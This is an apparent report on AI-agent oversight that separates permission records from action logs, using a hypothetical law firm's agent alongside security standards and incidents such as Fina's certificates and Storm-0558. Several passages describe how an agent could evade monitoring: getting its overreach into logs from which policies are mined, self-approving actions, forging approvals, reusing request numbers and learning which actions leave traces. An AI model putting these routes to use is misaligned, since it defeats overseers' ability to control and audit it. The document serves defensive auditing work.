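The monitor can still use the gate's decision if it treats "allowed" as one fact about the action and not as a reason to stop checking. It could examine permitted actions in sequence, looking for access to a restricted file followed by a message to an outsider. It could also judge each action before seeing the gate's decision, so that the decision doesn't influence its judgment. Both methods bring back some of the false alarms the firm wanted to avoid. Random checks take less work but can easily miss rare misuse.

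### Generating permissions from old logs

Administrators often don't know exactly which permissions a program needs, so several tools generate rules from a log of what the program did or tried to do. The record of the program's behavior then becomes the standard for what it is allowed to do. If the program was overstepping its authority while the log was running, the new rules may permit it to continue.

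SELinux includes a tool for this called audit2allow. It reads the log of refused operations and writes rules that would have let them succeed. In one example in the manual, a program called `myapp` has been refused access to some configuration files. The tool produces this rule:

```
allow myapp_t etc_t:file { getattr open read };
```

The rule lets the program open, read and look up details of every file with the label `etc_t`, even if the program had tried to read only one. On 6 March, the law firm's gate refused the agent's request to delete unit-7. A tool that worked like audit2allow would similarly turn that refusal into permission to delete leases.

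Srivastava and Walsh tell administrators to make sure the new permissions don't create a security threat. They advise against "blindly implementing" the tool's sometimes broad suggestions and often prefer a narrower category for the program or its files. Red Hat's *Allowing Access*, a guide for administrators, treats the tool as a late resort, after an administrator has analysed the refusals and checked whether a corrected file label or an existing policy switch would solve the problem. The tool doesn't activate a rule package by itself, so an administrator can read the package first, though one in a hurry can skip this step.

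Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a tool that drafts access policies based mainly on past activity in an account. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the tool reviews up to 90 days of CloudTrail, the account's activity log, and writes a template listing the services and actions that a user or program used. The administrator can edit the template and use it to replace a broader policy. AWS presents this as a way to narrow access, and it often removes permissions that nobody needs.

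The template can still be wrong in both directions. AWS lists several limits:

- The review covers all CloudTrail events, including refused actions, so an administrator should check that no refused action has found its way into the template.
- The template can't identify individual actions in some kinds of activity, such as data events in Amazon's S3 file storage.
- CloudTrail doesn't track `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a set of access rights to a service, so the template leaves it out.

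A task that happens once a year may also fall outside the 90 days. AWS tells customers not to use policy generation for auditing and to use CloudTrail itself. This is right because a policy made from a log will permit much of what is in the log. If the law firm's agent had spent January reading personnel files, a policy generated in February could permit access to those files. An auditor comparing the January log with that policy would then find that they agreed.

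### What studies of policy mining measure

Researchers call the general method policy mining, and they disagree about how far a mined policy should go beyond its log. *Automatically reducing privilege for access control policies*, a paper from Amazon, assumes that a policy should allow only what a program was observed to use. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) holds that a policy should allow more, because a log contains only some of the actions that people are entitled to take. Neither approach can identify a permission that someone used but should never have had.

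Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, used 4.7 million CloudTrail events from 38 users at a software company over 16 months. They generated policies from one period, typically 30 days, and tested them on the next. With 30 days of data, their method granted more of the permissions that people later used than a simpler method did with 120 days.

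But the score depends on what counts as correct. Sanders and Yue count a permission as correctly granted if someone used it in the test period, and as excessive if nobody did. If an employee browsed customer files every month, a policy that allowed it would score better, even if the work didn't require it. Granting an emergency permission would lower the score if nobody needed it during the test period. The company's existing policy allowed staff to do almost anything, so its log recorded what they chose to do, whether or not anyone had judged it necessary. The study measures how well past use predicts later use, so a firm still has to decide which uses were legitimate.

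Logs are also sparse. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues, 2019) used some logs that contained barely 7% of all possible requests. Policies mined from such logs correctly authorized at least 40% of future requests, and in some cases 80%. The paper considered only policies with a false positive rate below 5%, but even a 5% rate would let through 500 of every 10,000 requests that should be refused. Cotrini and colleagues say that an administrator must review the mined policies and decide about the requests that the log barely covers.

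Wrong entries are also a problem. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) criticises earlier methods for being unable to handle logs in which some people were given too much access and others too little.

Human review helps only if the reviewer checks a change against the whole policy. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, cite earlier work finding that no mining method produces a completely accurate policy and that people must revise the output. In a related test, one of the researchers and three language models read five public policies and turned explicit restrictions into rules for refusing requests. Between 50% and 70% of these rules would have blocked something the policy allowed, usually because a different rule granted it. Used without checks, the four sets of rules would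 have withheld between 16% and 78% of the access the policies granted. These mistakes block legitimate work rather than permit misuse, but they show how easily a careful reader can misjudge a rule read in isolation.

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. It learned rules for two agent applications from 60 normal runs of each, covering the agent's inputs, working hours and order of tool calls. The gate caught 18 of 20 misleading or faulty cases and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 normal ones. With only 10 runs, the input rules were so general that they matched every possible input.

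Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens while the system is learning. This is a strong assumption for an AI agent, since one that oversteps in only 5% of its runs has about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 60 runs. They suggest discarding rare inputs or having staff review them. Discarding them would remove occasional mistakes but not those the agent makes every day.

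Their published example also shows how hard it is to review a generated rule. They describe it as limiting a research agent to text files in two folders, "Cars" and "AI". The pattern they print has three alternatives, simplified here:

```
Cars/[anything].txt
AI/ai-[anything]-2025.txt
[anything].txt
```

The last line allows any text file whose path has no spaces, including `personnel/salaries.txt`. A reviewer who relied on the description would approve a rule that allowed far more than described.

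*RATION* (2026) combines permission rules from two sources. Earlier runs of similar tasks supply a list of expected tools and typical limits on their use. The user's request supplies other rules, which might restrict an email to one address. Labelling each rule with its source would help an auditor, since only the rules from the request can be traced to something the user asked for.

Old logs are a safer basis for removing permissions than for adding them. Cotrini and colleagues describe comparing a policy mined from logs with the current one to find permissions that nobody uses, so that an administrator can decide whether people still need them. If a firm does add a permission, a named person should approve it for a stated purpose, and it should apply only from the day of approval. The January readings of personnel files would then remain violations after the policy changed.

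### Approvals that come late or from the agent

A combined record can make an approval look earlier than it was. An entry in the style of Bindschaedler and colleagues includes the effect of the action, so the recorder can't finish it until the action is over. The entry's hash shows only that the approval was there by then, not that it existed before the action, because the approval time is just another value that someone entered.

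The harness may also fill in the name itself. Suppose the law firm's software records approvals like this:

```
action        email unit-7 summary to outside counsel
approved by   m.ortiz
```

If the agent can write both lines, it can approve its own email, and the entry would look the same as if Ortiz had read and approved the email. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action, rather than a line of text.

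The signature should have its own entry, written before the action, and the later entry can refer to it by its hash. The approver's key should be on a device that the agent can't operate. Otherwise the agent might produce a valid signature in Ortiz's name. Even then, the auditor needs proof that the signature came before the action, such as a single-use value required to send the email.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* raises two further questions that a log alone can't settle: whether the authority behind an action was still valid when the agent used it, and whether a person could have intervened. If the agent displayed its plan at 14:20:30 and sent the email a second later, Ortiz had the authority to stop it but no practical chance to do so. Labeling the email "supervised" would hide this unless the record also showed when the request appeared on Ortiz's screen.

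### Two records that fail together

The firm can keep two records in separate files and still have both fail for the same reason.

| What the records share | Failure | What an auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system | An intruder signs in as an administrator, issues a grant and uses it | A valid grant and a matching action |
| Clock | The clock is a day slow, so an action on 1 April appears under 31 March | An action within the grant's dates |
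| Storage | A failed disk destroys both records for one afternoon | Two gaps at the same time, and no way to reach a verdict |
| Language model | The model takes "tidy up" to include deletion, both when it writes the rules and when it reviews the log | A permitted deletion that the monitor accepts |

In the first, second and fourth cases, the records agree because they contain the same error. An independent identity check, clock or reviewer might have produced a discrepancy for the auditor to investigate.

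Uchibeke's gate also relies on signatures for both the agent's passport and the decision records, and its design assumes that nobody has compromised the signing keys. An intruder who controlled all of the keys could forge a permission and a matching decision.

The machine that runs the agent is another shared point of failure. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that nobody can trust new entries to be true once an intruder fully controls the machine. Their system can protect only the history from before the break-in, and only with something outside the intruder's control, such as a copy of the log on another machine or hashes already published elsewhere.

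A simple sum shows how much a shared weakness matters. Suppose the firm has two checks, and each misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

Now suppose 30% of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a faulty clock. That shared part is 3% of all violations, and both checks miss it together. Each check also misses another 7% for reasons of its own:

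0.03 + (0.07 × 0.07) = 0.0349, or about 3.5%

Out of 1,000 violations, about 35 get past both checks instead of 10. The 30% is assumed for this example, and a firm would have to estimate its own figure. On these numbers, money is better spent on reducing the shared part of the misses. Halving that part lowers the number of violations that get through to about 20, while halving the misses particular to each check lowers it only to about 31. A third check with the same weakness would achieve little, because it would also miss the 30 violations in the shared part.

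### Shared identifiers and shared control

Keeping records independent doesn't mean that they should have nothing in common. An auditor can match them much more easily if they use the same request number, names and time format. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* uses a shared identifier to gather all the records of one workflow and to show which are missing. For the law firm's email, the result might be:

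```
authorization server   8841   approved by m.ortiz
agent log              8841   email sent
mail gateway           8841   email delivered
```

The auditor can use the request number to match the three entries. The number doesn't let the agent change the gateway's entry or let the gateway change the approval. But if one administrator's account can edit all three records, that administrator can remove request 8841 from each of them, and the records will still agree.

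Comparing the two records can reveal accidents, but it provides little protection against a person or program that can change both so that they still match. Someone who steals a key that gives access to both records could do the same.

An agent that chooses its own request numbers could reuse one for a second email, making that email look like a duplicate entry. The authorization server should therefore issue the numbers. The gateway should record every email it handles, even those without a number, because a log of only numbered emails would leave out any that never went through authorization.

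Clocks need a similar compromise. If every component copies the time from one machine, an error in that machine's clock affects every record. Each component can instead keep its own clock and regularly log how far it differs from an outside reference, so that times remain comparable and a faulty clock can be detected.

The firm can still have the convenience of a single record by copying entries from each source into one searchable timeline, as long as the originals stay with their separate writers. Staff would use the timeline for everyday questions, and an auditor would check the originals in a dispute.

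### What separation costs

Separate records disagree even when nobody has done anything wrong. If two logs each independently lose one entry in 1,000, an auditor checking 10,000 legitimate emails would find about 20 without a match and have to investigate each one. Software updates add more mismatches when one team renames a field and the other doesn't.

Separating the two records can also prevent useful tools from working. AWS Control Tower, which manages groups of AWS accounts, stores their activity logs in a separate archive account and restricts changes to the access settings there. AWS's policy generator can't use those logs, partly because the administrator can't give it the access it needs. Even without Control Tower, a company that keeps its logs in another account has to set up access in both accounts. This inconvenience is hard to avoid because making the logs easier for tools to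 reach may also help intruders reach them.

An outside recorder can slow the agent down. If the gate waits for the recorder to confirm each entry, every action takes longer, and the agent stops when the recorder does. If the gate doesn't wait, a crash may lose the latest entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose not to wait. Their system publishes one hash for each batch of events on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. In batches of 100, this cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. Smaller batches would cost more, while larger ones would let an intruder rewrite more entries before the next hash went out.

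Finally, the firm has more data to protect. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can open only those three. Anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, can open everything in it. The firm also has to keep the encrypted contents for as long as an auditor may need them. If it loses them, the published hash can still show that an entry existed, but nobody can read the entry.

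## How security auditing separates permission from logging

Accountants and computer security staff kept separate records long before they oversaw AI agents, despite the drawbacks. Their main principle is separation of duties, which means that a person or system that permits or performs an action should not also control the record of it. Security standards apply this principle to the people who grant access and the people who manage logs, but they are less strict than one might expect. The evidence that separation works is mostly indirect.

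### The Clark-Wilson model

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney set out the best-known model of this kind in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military computer security had focused on keeping secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worried more about fraud and error and had long controlled both with bookkeeping rules that a computer could help enforce. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, their paper prompted a workshop that October on how to model the integrity of information.

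In one of their examples, four employees handle a purchase. One authorizes the order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorizes payment. An employee who could do all four could pay an invented supplier for goods that never existed. The records would all agree, so someone would have to count the stock to discover the fraud. *Commercial Security*, a page from the University of Cambridge, explains that the model treats a company's data as a description of real things, such as stock and cash, that people can check.

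The model's main rules are:

1. Users can change protected data only through certified procedures, which are programs that someone has checked to make sure they leave valid data valid.
2. The system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data.
3. Someone certifies that the list keeps incompatible duties apart.
4. Every procedure adds an entry to a log, with enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct what it did. Procedures can add to the log but can't overwrite it.
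5. Anyone who can certify a procedure, or change the list of who may run it, can't run it.

The list is an authorization record. In Lampson's access matrix, the law firm's agent might have permission to write to the client ledger. A Clark-Wilson list also specifies how:

```
user          procedure        data
lease-agent   record rent      client ledger
m.ortiz       approve refund   client ledger
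```

The agent can record a rent payment but can't overwrite a balance. If it also has a shell command that can edit the ledger file, the firm has broken the first rule. The log may also be incomplete, because the agent can change the ledger without running a procedure that writes an entry.

The model lets the procedure that changes the ledger also write the log entry, so an auditor has to trust whoever certified the procedure. That was reasonable for a short accounting program, but an agent's harness is much larger and changes often. The experiment with aider showed that a harness can write false entries even if nobody alters the log afterwards.

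### Five controls in the NIST catalogue

NIST publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies that many companies also use. Five of its controls divide permission from logging:

| Control | What it requires | Example at the law firm |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify the duties that need different people, and set access rights to match | One person manages the agent's grants and another manages its logs |
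| AC-6(9), logging of privileged functions | Log each use of a privileged function, such as creating an account or changing a security control | An administrator who widens the agent's grant leaves a log entry |
| AU-6, review of audit records | Regularly review the logs for inappropriate or unusual activity, and report it | Someone looks into a download at 2:40 in the morning |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorized access, change and deletion, and alert someone if it happens | An alert goes out when an entry disappears |
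| AU-9(4), access by a subset of privileged users | Let only a chosen group of privileged users manage logging | The administrator who manages grants can't switch off the log |

As reproduced in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, AU-9 protects both log entries and the settings that determine what a system logs. An administrator can hide an action just as well by turning off logging beforehand as by deleting the entry later.

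People with privileged access may themselves be audited, and they could make the log unreliable by stopping it or changing its entries. NIST gives this reason for AU-9(4), as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*. Truyo's *AU.L2-3.3.9* reproduces similar guidance for US defence contractors.

In its discussion of AC-5, NIST says that the staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions, but the control itself lets each organisation decide which duties to separate. AU-9(4) restricts log management to a limited group but doesn't bar the access administrator from that group. A firm could therefore give one person both jobs and still comply with the text of both controls, although it would be ignoring NIST's explanation of them.

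Open Security Architecture lists stronger protections as enhancements to AU-9, including writing logs to write-once media, storing them on a physically separate system and protecting them with cryptography. NIST includes the separate system and the cryptography only in its baseline for high-impact systems, and leaves write-once media optional. An organisation that follows a lower baseline may keep a machine's log on that same machine, so an intruder who gets into the machine can also reach its log.

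The five controls are current. NIST finalized release 5.2.0 of the catalogue in August 2025, according to its *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*. The list of changes posted by Kyaw Myo Oo, a bank's information security officer, includes none of the five.

### How the payment card industry divides the work

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) applies to businesses that handle payment card data. It covers access rights in Requirement 7 and logs in Requirement 10. Version 4.0.1 was still current in June 2026, when the council invited suggestions for the next version, including on AI, in its *Request for Comments*.

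Under Requirement 7, a business must deny all access by default, give each account only the rights its work needs, and have authorized staff approve those rights. An assessor compares each account's rights with the documented approvals. This can reveal a right that nobody approved, but it doesn't cover what the account did.

Requirement 10 covers what people and programs did. The business must log every individual's access to cardholder data, every action by an administrator and every failed attempt to gain access. Each entry must include the user, the type of event, when it happened, whether it succeeded, where it came from and what it affected, but needn't include the approval behind the action. The business must also log whenever anyone accesses the logs or whenever logging is stopped or paused, because intruders often turn off logging before they act.

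Both requirements apply when permissions change. If an administrator raises an account's privileges, Requirement 7 calls for an approval and Requirement 10 calls for a log entry. An auditor can compare the two records to find changes that nobody approved. But neither requires a business to match every ordinary action with an approval, as Zhao does with the March emails.

Like NIST, the PCI Security Standards Council recommends, but does not require, that different people administer access and audit functions.

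### Reviewing a right and reviewing its use

Both standards call for two routine reviews. NIST once had a single control for supervising and reviewing access, but withdrew it and moved its content into separate controls for managing accounts and reviewing logs. Under PCI DSS, the reviews differ in almost every respect:

| | Access review | Log review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should this account still have this right? | Did the account use this right properly? |
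| Evidence | The account's rights and its current job | Log entries, often compared with normal activity |
| Who decides | Management | Automated tools, with staff to follow up |
| How often | At least every six months for people's accounts | At least daily for security events, critical systems and systems that handle card data |
| Usual remedy | Remove or narrow the right | Investigate what happened |

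Suppose the law firm's agent works through an account called `lease-agent`, which had two rights in the first half of the year:

```
right                    reason                  use
read leases              daily summaries         every working day
change tenants'          project that ended      none
bank details             on 30 January
```

The second right should have ended with the project. A log reviewer has no reason to notice it because the agent never used it. A manager who reviews the account's rights on 30 June can see that the project finished five months earlier and remove the right.

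Now suppose an intruder used the account's stolen credentials at 2:40 on 9 May to download 40 leases from an unfamiliar network address. The June access review can't reveal the intrusion, because the agent still needs to read leases and the manager correctly renews that right. A log reviewer could detect it on 9 May from the time and the address, even though the account had permission for every download.

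Both reviewers can miss some faults. If the agent had changed a tenant's bank details on 2 March, the log reviewer might have passed the entry because the account had the right to make the change. In June, the manager would remove the right but might not ask whether anyone had used it. The firm can catch such faults by searching the log for every use of a right after the date when the account stopped needing it.

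A six-month review cycle suits employees who change jobs occasionally, but it is too slow for agents, whose permissions may last an hour. An administrator could give the agent access to personnel files in February and withdraw it in March, and a June review of current rights would show neither change. PCI DSS lets each business set the review interval for accounts that programs use, based on its own risk analysis. For short-lived permissions, the firm would do better to review the log of permission changes.

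### Who may do what to each record

These standards don't yet include a table of controls for AI agents. NIST plans versions of its catalogue for single agents and for groups of agents, but NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposals in October 2026. (The title follows a September executive order telling US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".)

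The table below applies the existing rules to the law firm. The access administrator manages grants, and the log administrator manages log storage and settings. A cross marks a combination that breaks the rules or their accompanying guidance.

| Record | Write | Change | Read | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Access administrator<br>✗ Agent<br>✗ Log administrator | Access administrator, by adding a new version<br>✗ Agent<br>✗ Log administrator | Gate, agent, access reviewers, auditor | ✗ Anyone, while an auditor may need them |
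| Gate's decision records | Gate<br>✗ Agent | ✗ Anyone | Log reviewers, auditor<br>✗ Agent | Log administrator, after the retention period<br>✗ Agent<br>✗ Access administrator |
| Harness's action log | Harness | ✗ Anyone | Log reviewers, auditor | Log administrator, after the retention period<br>✗ Agent<br>✗ Access administrator |
| Mail gateway's action log | Gateway<br>✗ Agent and harness | ✗ Anyone | Log reviewers, auditor<br>✗ Agent | Log administrator, after the retention period<br>✗ Agent<br>✗ Access administrator |
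| Logging settings | Log administrator<br>✗ Agent<br>✗ Access administrator | Log administrator, leaving a log entry<br>✗ Agent<br>✗ Access administrator | Log reviewers, auditor | Log administrator, leaving a log entry<br>✗ Agent<br>✗ Access administrator |

Some of the crosses have more authority behind them than others. PCI DSS requires businesses to protect log files from changes by individuals and to keep them for at least 12 months. The rule against one person administering both access and logs comes from guidance in both standards. The crosses against the agent extend Clark and Wilson's rule that nobody who runs a procedure may decide who can run it, and NIST's concern about people who manage logs of their own activity. Neither standard requires keeping old versions of grants, but without them an auditor can't reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do on a past date.

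The agent may read its own grants, because it needs to know its limits. It doesn't need to read the gate's or the gateway's log, where it could learn which of its actions leave a trace. PCI DSS allows only people whose jobs require it to read logs. SPARTA's *AU-9(6)* reproduces a NIST enhancement that gives chosen privileged users read-only access, which would let a log reviewer search entries but not remove them.

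The harness still writes its own log, so the gateway's log has to be out of its reach.

An access administrator, whose job is to grant rights, can bypass all the restrictions in the table by granting themselves the right to manage logs. NIST warns that violations of this kind can span several systems, and tells organisations to consider those systems together. The law firm could require a second person to approve any change to the log administrator's role, and send an alert about each change to someone outside the IT team. Whoever owns the firm's cloud account may still be able to override both administrators, so the firm has reason to keep a copy of the logs with another provider.

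### Evidence that separation works

Figures on who discovers intrusions give some idea of how well organisations watch their own systems. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigated in 2025. The victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. They heard from the attackers in 14% of cases and from other outsiders in 34%.

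Attackers went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In cases of espionage and of North Korean workers who got IT jobs under false pretences, the median was 122 days. A news report reposted on longform.social gives a median of 9 days when victims discovered the intrusion themselves and 25 days when outsiders told them. Good logs may explain part of that difference, but intrusions that victims miss are probably harder to find.

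These figures cover only Mandiant's investigations, and a company that catches an intruder within an hour may never call a consultant. The figures also aren't broken down by whether companies separate access from logging, so they don't show that separation caused the rise from 43% to 52%.

Mandiant's investigators found that skilled attackers cleared system logs and disguised changes to files, which made it almost impossible to work out what they had stolen. Mandiant recommends forwarding logs to a central store immediately and raising an alert if a log stops unexpectedly. It also considers the common 90-day retention period too short. Intrusions that used one hidden program, BRICKSTORM, lasted an average of 393 days, which is longer than even the 12 months of logs that PCI DSS requires.

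Research on fraud is more directly relevant to separation of duties. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by ACFE, an association of fraud examiners, analyses 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. Investigators attributed more than half to missing internal controls or to someone overriding existing ones. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

Frauds by one person caused a median loss of $55,000, compared with $324,000 when three or more people took part. This fits the theory that separation forces a thief to find accomplices, and that accomplices can defeat the separation. But larger thefts may need more people anyway. The comparison also can't show how many frauds separation prevented, because a study of investigated cases leaves out people who gave up.

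ACFE also reports that surprise audits, management review and proactive data monitoring were each associated with frauds that caused roughly half the losses and lasted roughly half as long. Companies that adopt these controls may differ in other ways, such as having more money or more careful managers. Investigators who look back on a fraud can also usually find a control that might have stopped it.

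None of this isolates the effect of the rule that one person shouldn't administer both permissions and logs. A fair test would compare similar organisations with and without the rule, or introduce it at some branches of a company before others. For now, the case for the rule rests on long experience in accounting and on the argument that a person who controls both records can make them match. That argument is strong enough to justify the rule where it costs little, but it doesn't establish how much a firm should spend on it.

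### Small teams, unread logs and reviews for show

A firm with one IT administrator can't divide the work between two people. For such cases, the PCI Security Standards Council suggests assigning duties so that no one controls a process from start to finish without an independent check. One person might configure a system while another approves the changes. At the law firm, the administrator could manage both permissions and logs if Ortiz approved changes to the logging settings and an outside provider kept a copy of every entry.

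Small organisations may need such a check at least as much as large ones. In ACFE's study, those with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss, $126,000, compared with $100,000 to $123,000 in the larger size groups. The difference is modest, but a small business is less able to absorb the same loss.

Another objection is that separation achieves nothing if nobody reads the logs. ACFE's figures give this some support, since tips uncovered 43% of frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. The PCI Security Standards Council accepts that reading logs by hand is difficult even for one or two systems. Its standard has required automated log review since 31 March 2025. Businesses must also follow up on what the review finds and respond promptly if the review software fails.

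An unread log can still be useful later. Anthropic learned in July about an April break-in because it had kept the records, and a company that had deleted them after 90 days might have learned nothing. Keeping even unread logs out of an administrator's reach is therefore worthwhile, although it does not stop the harm sooner.

Reviews can also become a formality. PCI DSS requires management to acknowledge that each account's access remains appropriate. An assessor then examines the documented results and interviews the staff responsible. But a manager who approves 300 accounts in ten minutes produces much the same paperwork as one who checks each one.

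The law firm can test its reviews by planting faults. Before the June access review, it could give `lease-agent` a harmless right that the agent doesn't need, such as access to an empty folder. It could also have someone use the account to download a dummy lease at night from an unfamiliar address. If the reviews work, the manager will remove the right and the log reviewer will report the download. The testers would need to record the test where neither reviewer can see it, so that they can later tell the planted download from a real one.

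## Three security cases where permission and record were kept apart

Web certificates, sign-in tokens and hospital records show how people use separate records from day to day, and why they sometimes fail to, which statistics on fraud and intrusions don't. All three systems record permissions separately from actions, but they differ in who holds each record and in whether anyone compares them.

### Permission to issue a web certificate

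When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that links a cryptographic key to the site's name. A certification authority (CA) signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browsers and other programs trust many CAs, and each is technically able to issue a certificate for any site, so a single careless CA can put every site at risk.

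A site's owner can keep an authorization record that says which CAs may issue its certificates. Hallam-Baker, Stradling and Hoffman-Andrews (2019), in *DNS Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) Resource Record*, set out the standard, also known as RFC 8659. The owner publishes the record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The law firm's record might be, in simplified form:

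```
firm.example    issue    "ca1.example.net"
```

Before issuing a certificate for `mail.firm.example`, a CA has to look for a CAA record under that name. If there is none, it looks under `firm.example`, and then further up. If it finds no record, CAA places no restriction on it, so an owner who wants no certificates issued has to publish a record that names no CA. The document agent's grant, by contrast, forbids anything it leaves out.

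The CAA record restricts the CA, but the CA is also the one that checks the record. Hallam-Baker and colleagues acknowledge that CAA works only if CAs observe it. CAA also doesn't stop a permitted CA from issuing a certificate to the wrong person.

### Public logs of what CAs issued

Certificate authorities (CAs) issue certificates for websites, and other organizations log them. In 2011, someone hacked DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and used its keys to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates. The attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs run by several independent organizations. As Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains, many browsers now refuse a certificate without signed proof that at least two logs have recorded it. The logs let a domain's owner find a bad certificate, but they don't prevent a CA from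 issuing one.

The owner compares the logs with the certificates it requested. A browser might seem able to make a similar check, since it has the certificate and can look up the CAA record. The standard forbids browsers from using CAA in this way, because a CAA record shows only the permissions in force now. Suppose the law firm changes its CA:

```
10 January   the firm's record permits only ca1
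12 January   ca1 issues a certificate valid for one year
1 June       the firm changes its record to permit only ca2
2 June       a browser receives the certificate from ca1
```

A browser that compared the certificate with the record on 2 June would reject it, although ca1 had permission when it issued the certificate. The browser would also accept a certificate that ca1 had issued without permission if the firm had since added ca1 to its record.

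Hallam-Baker and colleagues do let outside evaluators treat a mismatch as a possible sign of a violation, as long as they consider that the record may have changed. If the owner uses DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records, the CA can also keep evidence of the earlier permission by saving the signed answer it received before issuing the certificate. An auditor could then check the certificate against the permission of 12 January instead of the one in force in June.

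### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a public service at the IP address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up website names. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority (CA), issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had been testing its own systems and had entered the address by mistake.

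A CAA record would not have helped, because the standard covers domain names and 1.1.1.1 is an IP address. Fina was still required, like any CA, to check who controls whatever it certifies. It evidently did not, since most of the other names on the certificates weren't registered.

Fina submitted the certificates to the public logs, so anyone could have found them. According to Cloudflare's account, this is what followed, in UTC:

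```
18 February 2024      the first certificate becomes valid
26 August 2025        the twelfth becomes valid
1 September           a post about the problem appears on the
                      forum Hacker News
2 and 3 September     Cloudflare receives two reports and
                      misjudges both
3 September, 10:59    Cloudflare's team picks up a report on
                      a public mailing list
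3 September, 12:08    Cloudflare declares an incident
4 September, 06:33    Fina revokes the last certificate
```

The evidence was public for more than 18 months before anyone reported it. Fina had already revoked nine of the twelve certificates, five of them within about half an hour, but three were still valid when the Hacker News post appeared. One of those had been valid since May. The remaining three were revoked less than 20 hours after the team read the report on the mailing list.

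Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice. It runs public certificate logs, along with a monitor that warns its customers about certificates they didn't authorize. It gave three reasons for missing its own:

- The monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses.
- Cloudflare hadn't built good enough filters, and it had too many names and certificates for staff to review the alerts by hand.
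- Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all of its domains.

The monitor therefore did not cover addresses, and neither did the CAA standard. In the other two failures, as with Anthropic's unread transcripts, the evidence was on file but nobody had looked at it.

Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. Most programs that connect to a service like 1.1.1.1 are not browsers and don't require proof that a certificate is in a log. If Fina had left the certificates out of the logs, these programs would have treated them the same way, and the owner would have had no log entries to find.

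Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed the matching private key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose devices trusted Fina. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Apple, Mozilla, Android and Chrome did not. Cloudflare could not have seen some kinds of interception, however, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. On 26 September, Cloudflare announced a public dashboard for monitoring certificates.

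### Tokens that the issuer never granted

After someone signs in to a company's systems, an identity system issues a token, and services such as email accept the token as proof of who the person is. The identity system can keep a record of every token it grants, and each service can log what people do with those tokens. The two logs might contain:

```
identity system
09:00   issued token 511 to a.reed

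mail service
09:01   token 511 opened a.reed's mailbox
09:07   token 512 opened a.reed's mailbox
```

Token 512 has no matching entry in the identity system's log. Either that log is incomplete or someone else made the token. An auditor with only the mail service's log would see two ordinary visits to a mailbox, and an auditor with only the identity system's log would see nothing wrong. Checking the token's signature may not help, because an intruder who has the signing key can produce a valid signature.

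Intruders used tokens like this in the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020. They got into many organizations through a tampered update to SolarWinds' network management software. At some of these organizations, they then reached cloud services with tokens that the victim's own identity system had never issued. The victim could look for cloud sign-ins that had no matching entry in its identity system's log. This works only if the victim kept both logs and the intruders hadn't altered the one on its premises.

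In the Storm-0558 intrusion, most victims had neither log. Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group linked to China. In May and June 2023, the group used tokens signed with a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US panel of government and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

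Microsoft ran both the identity system and the mail service. Customers could not see which tokens Microsoft had issued, and only those who paid for a premium licence could see a detailed log of who had opened their mailboxes.

| Victim | Mailbox log | What it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Had paid for it | Detected the intrusion itself and told Microsoft on 16 June |
| Commerce Department | Had not paid for it | Learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June and could not examine earlier activity |
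| UK organizations | Did not have it | The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had difficulty verifying what Microsoft said about earlier activity |

Microsoft turned on the detailed log for the Commerce Department after the attack, but it could not supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. It gave the department parts of other logs instead. Microsoft's first reports dated the intrusion to 21 June, but logs it provided later showed that the hackers had been in since 6 June.

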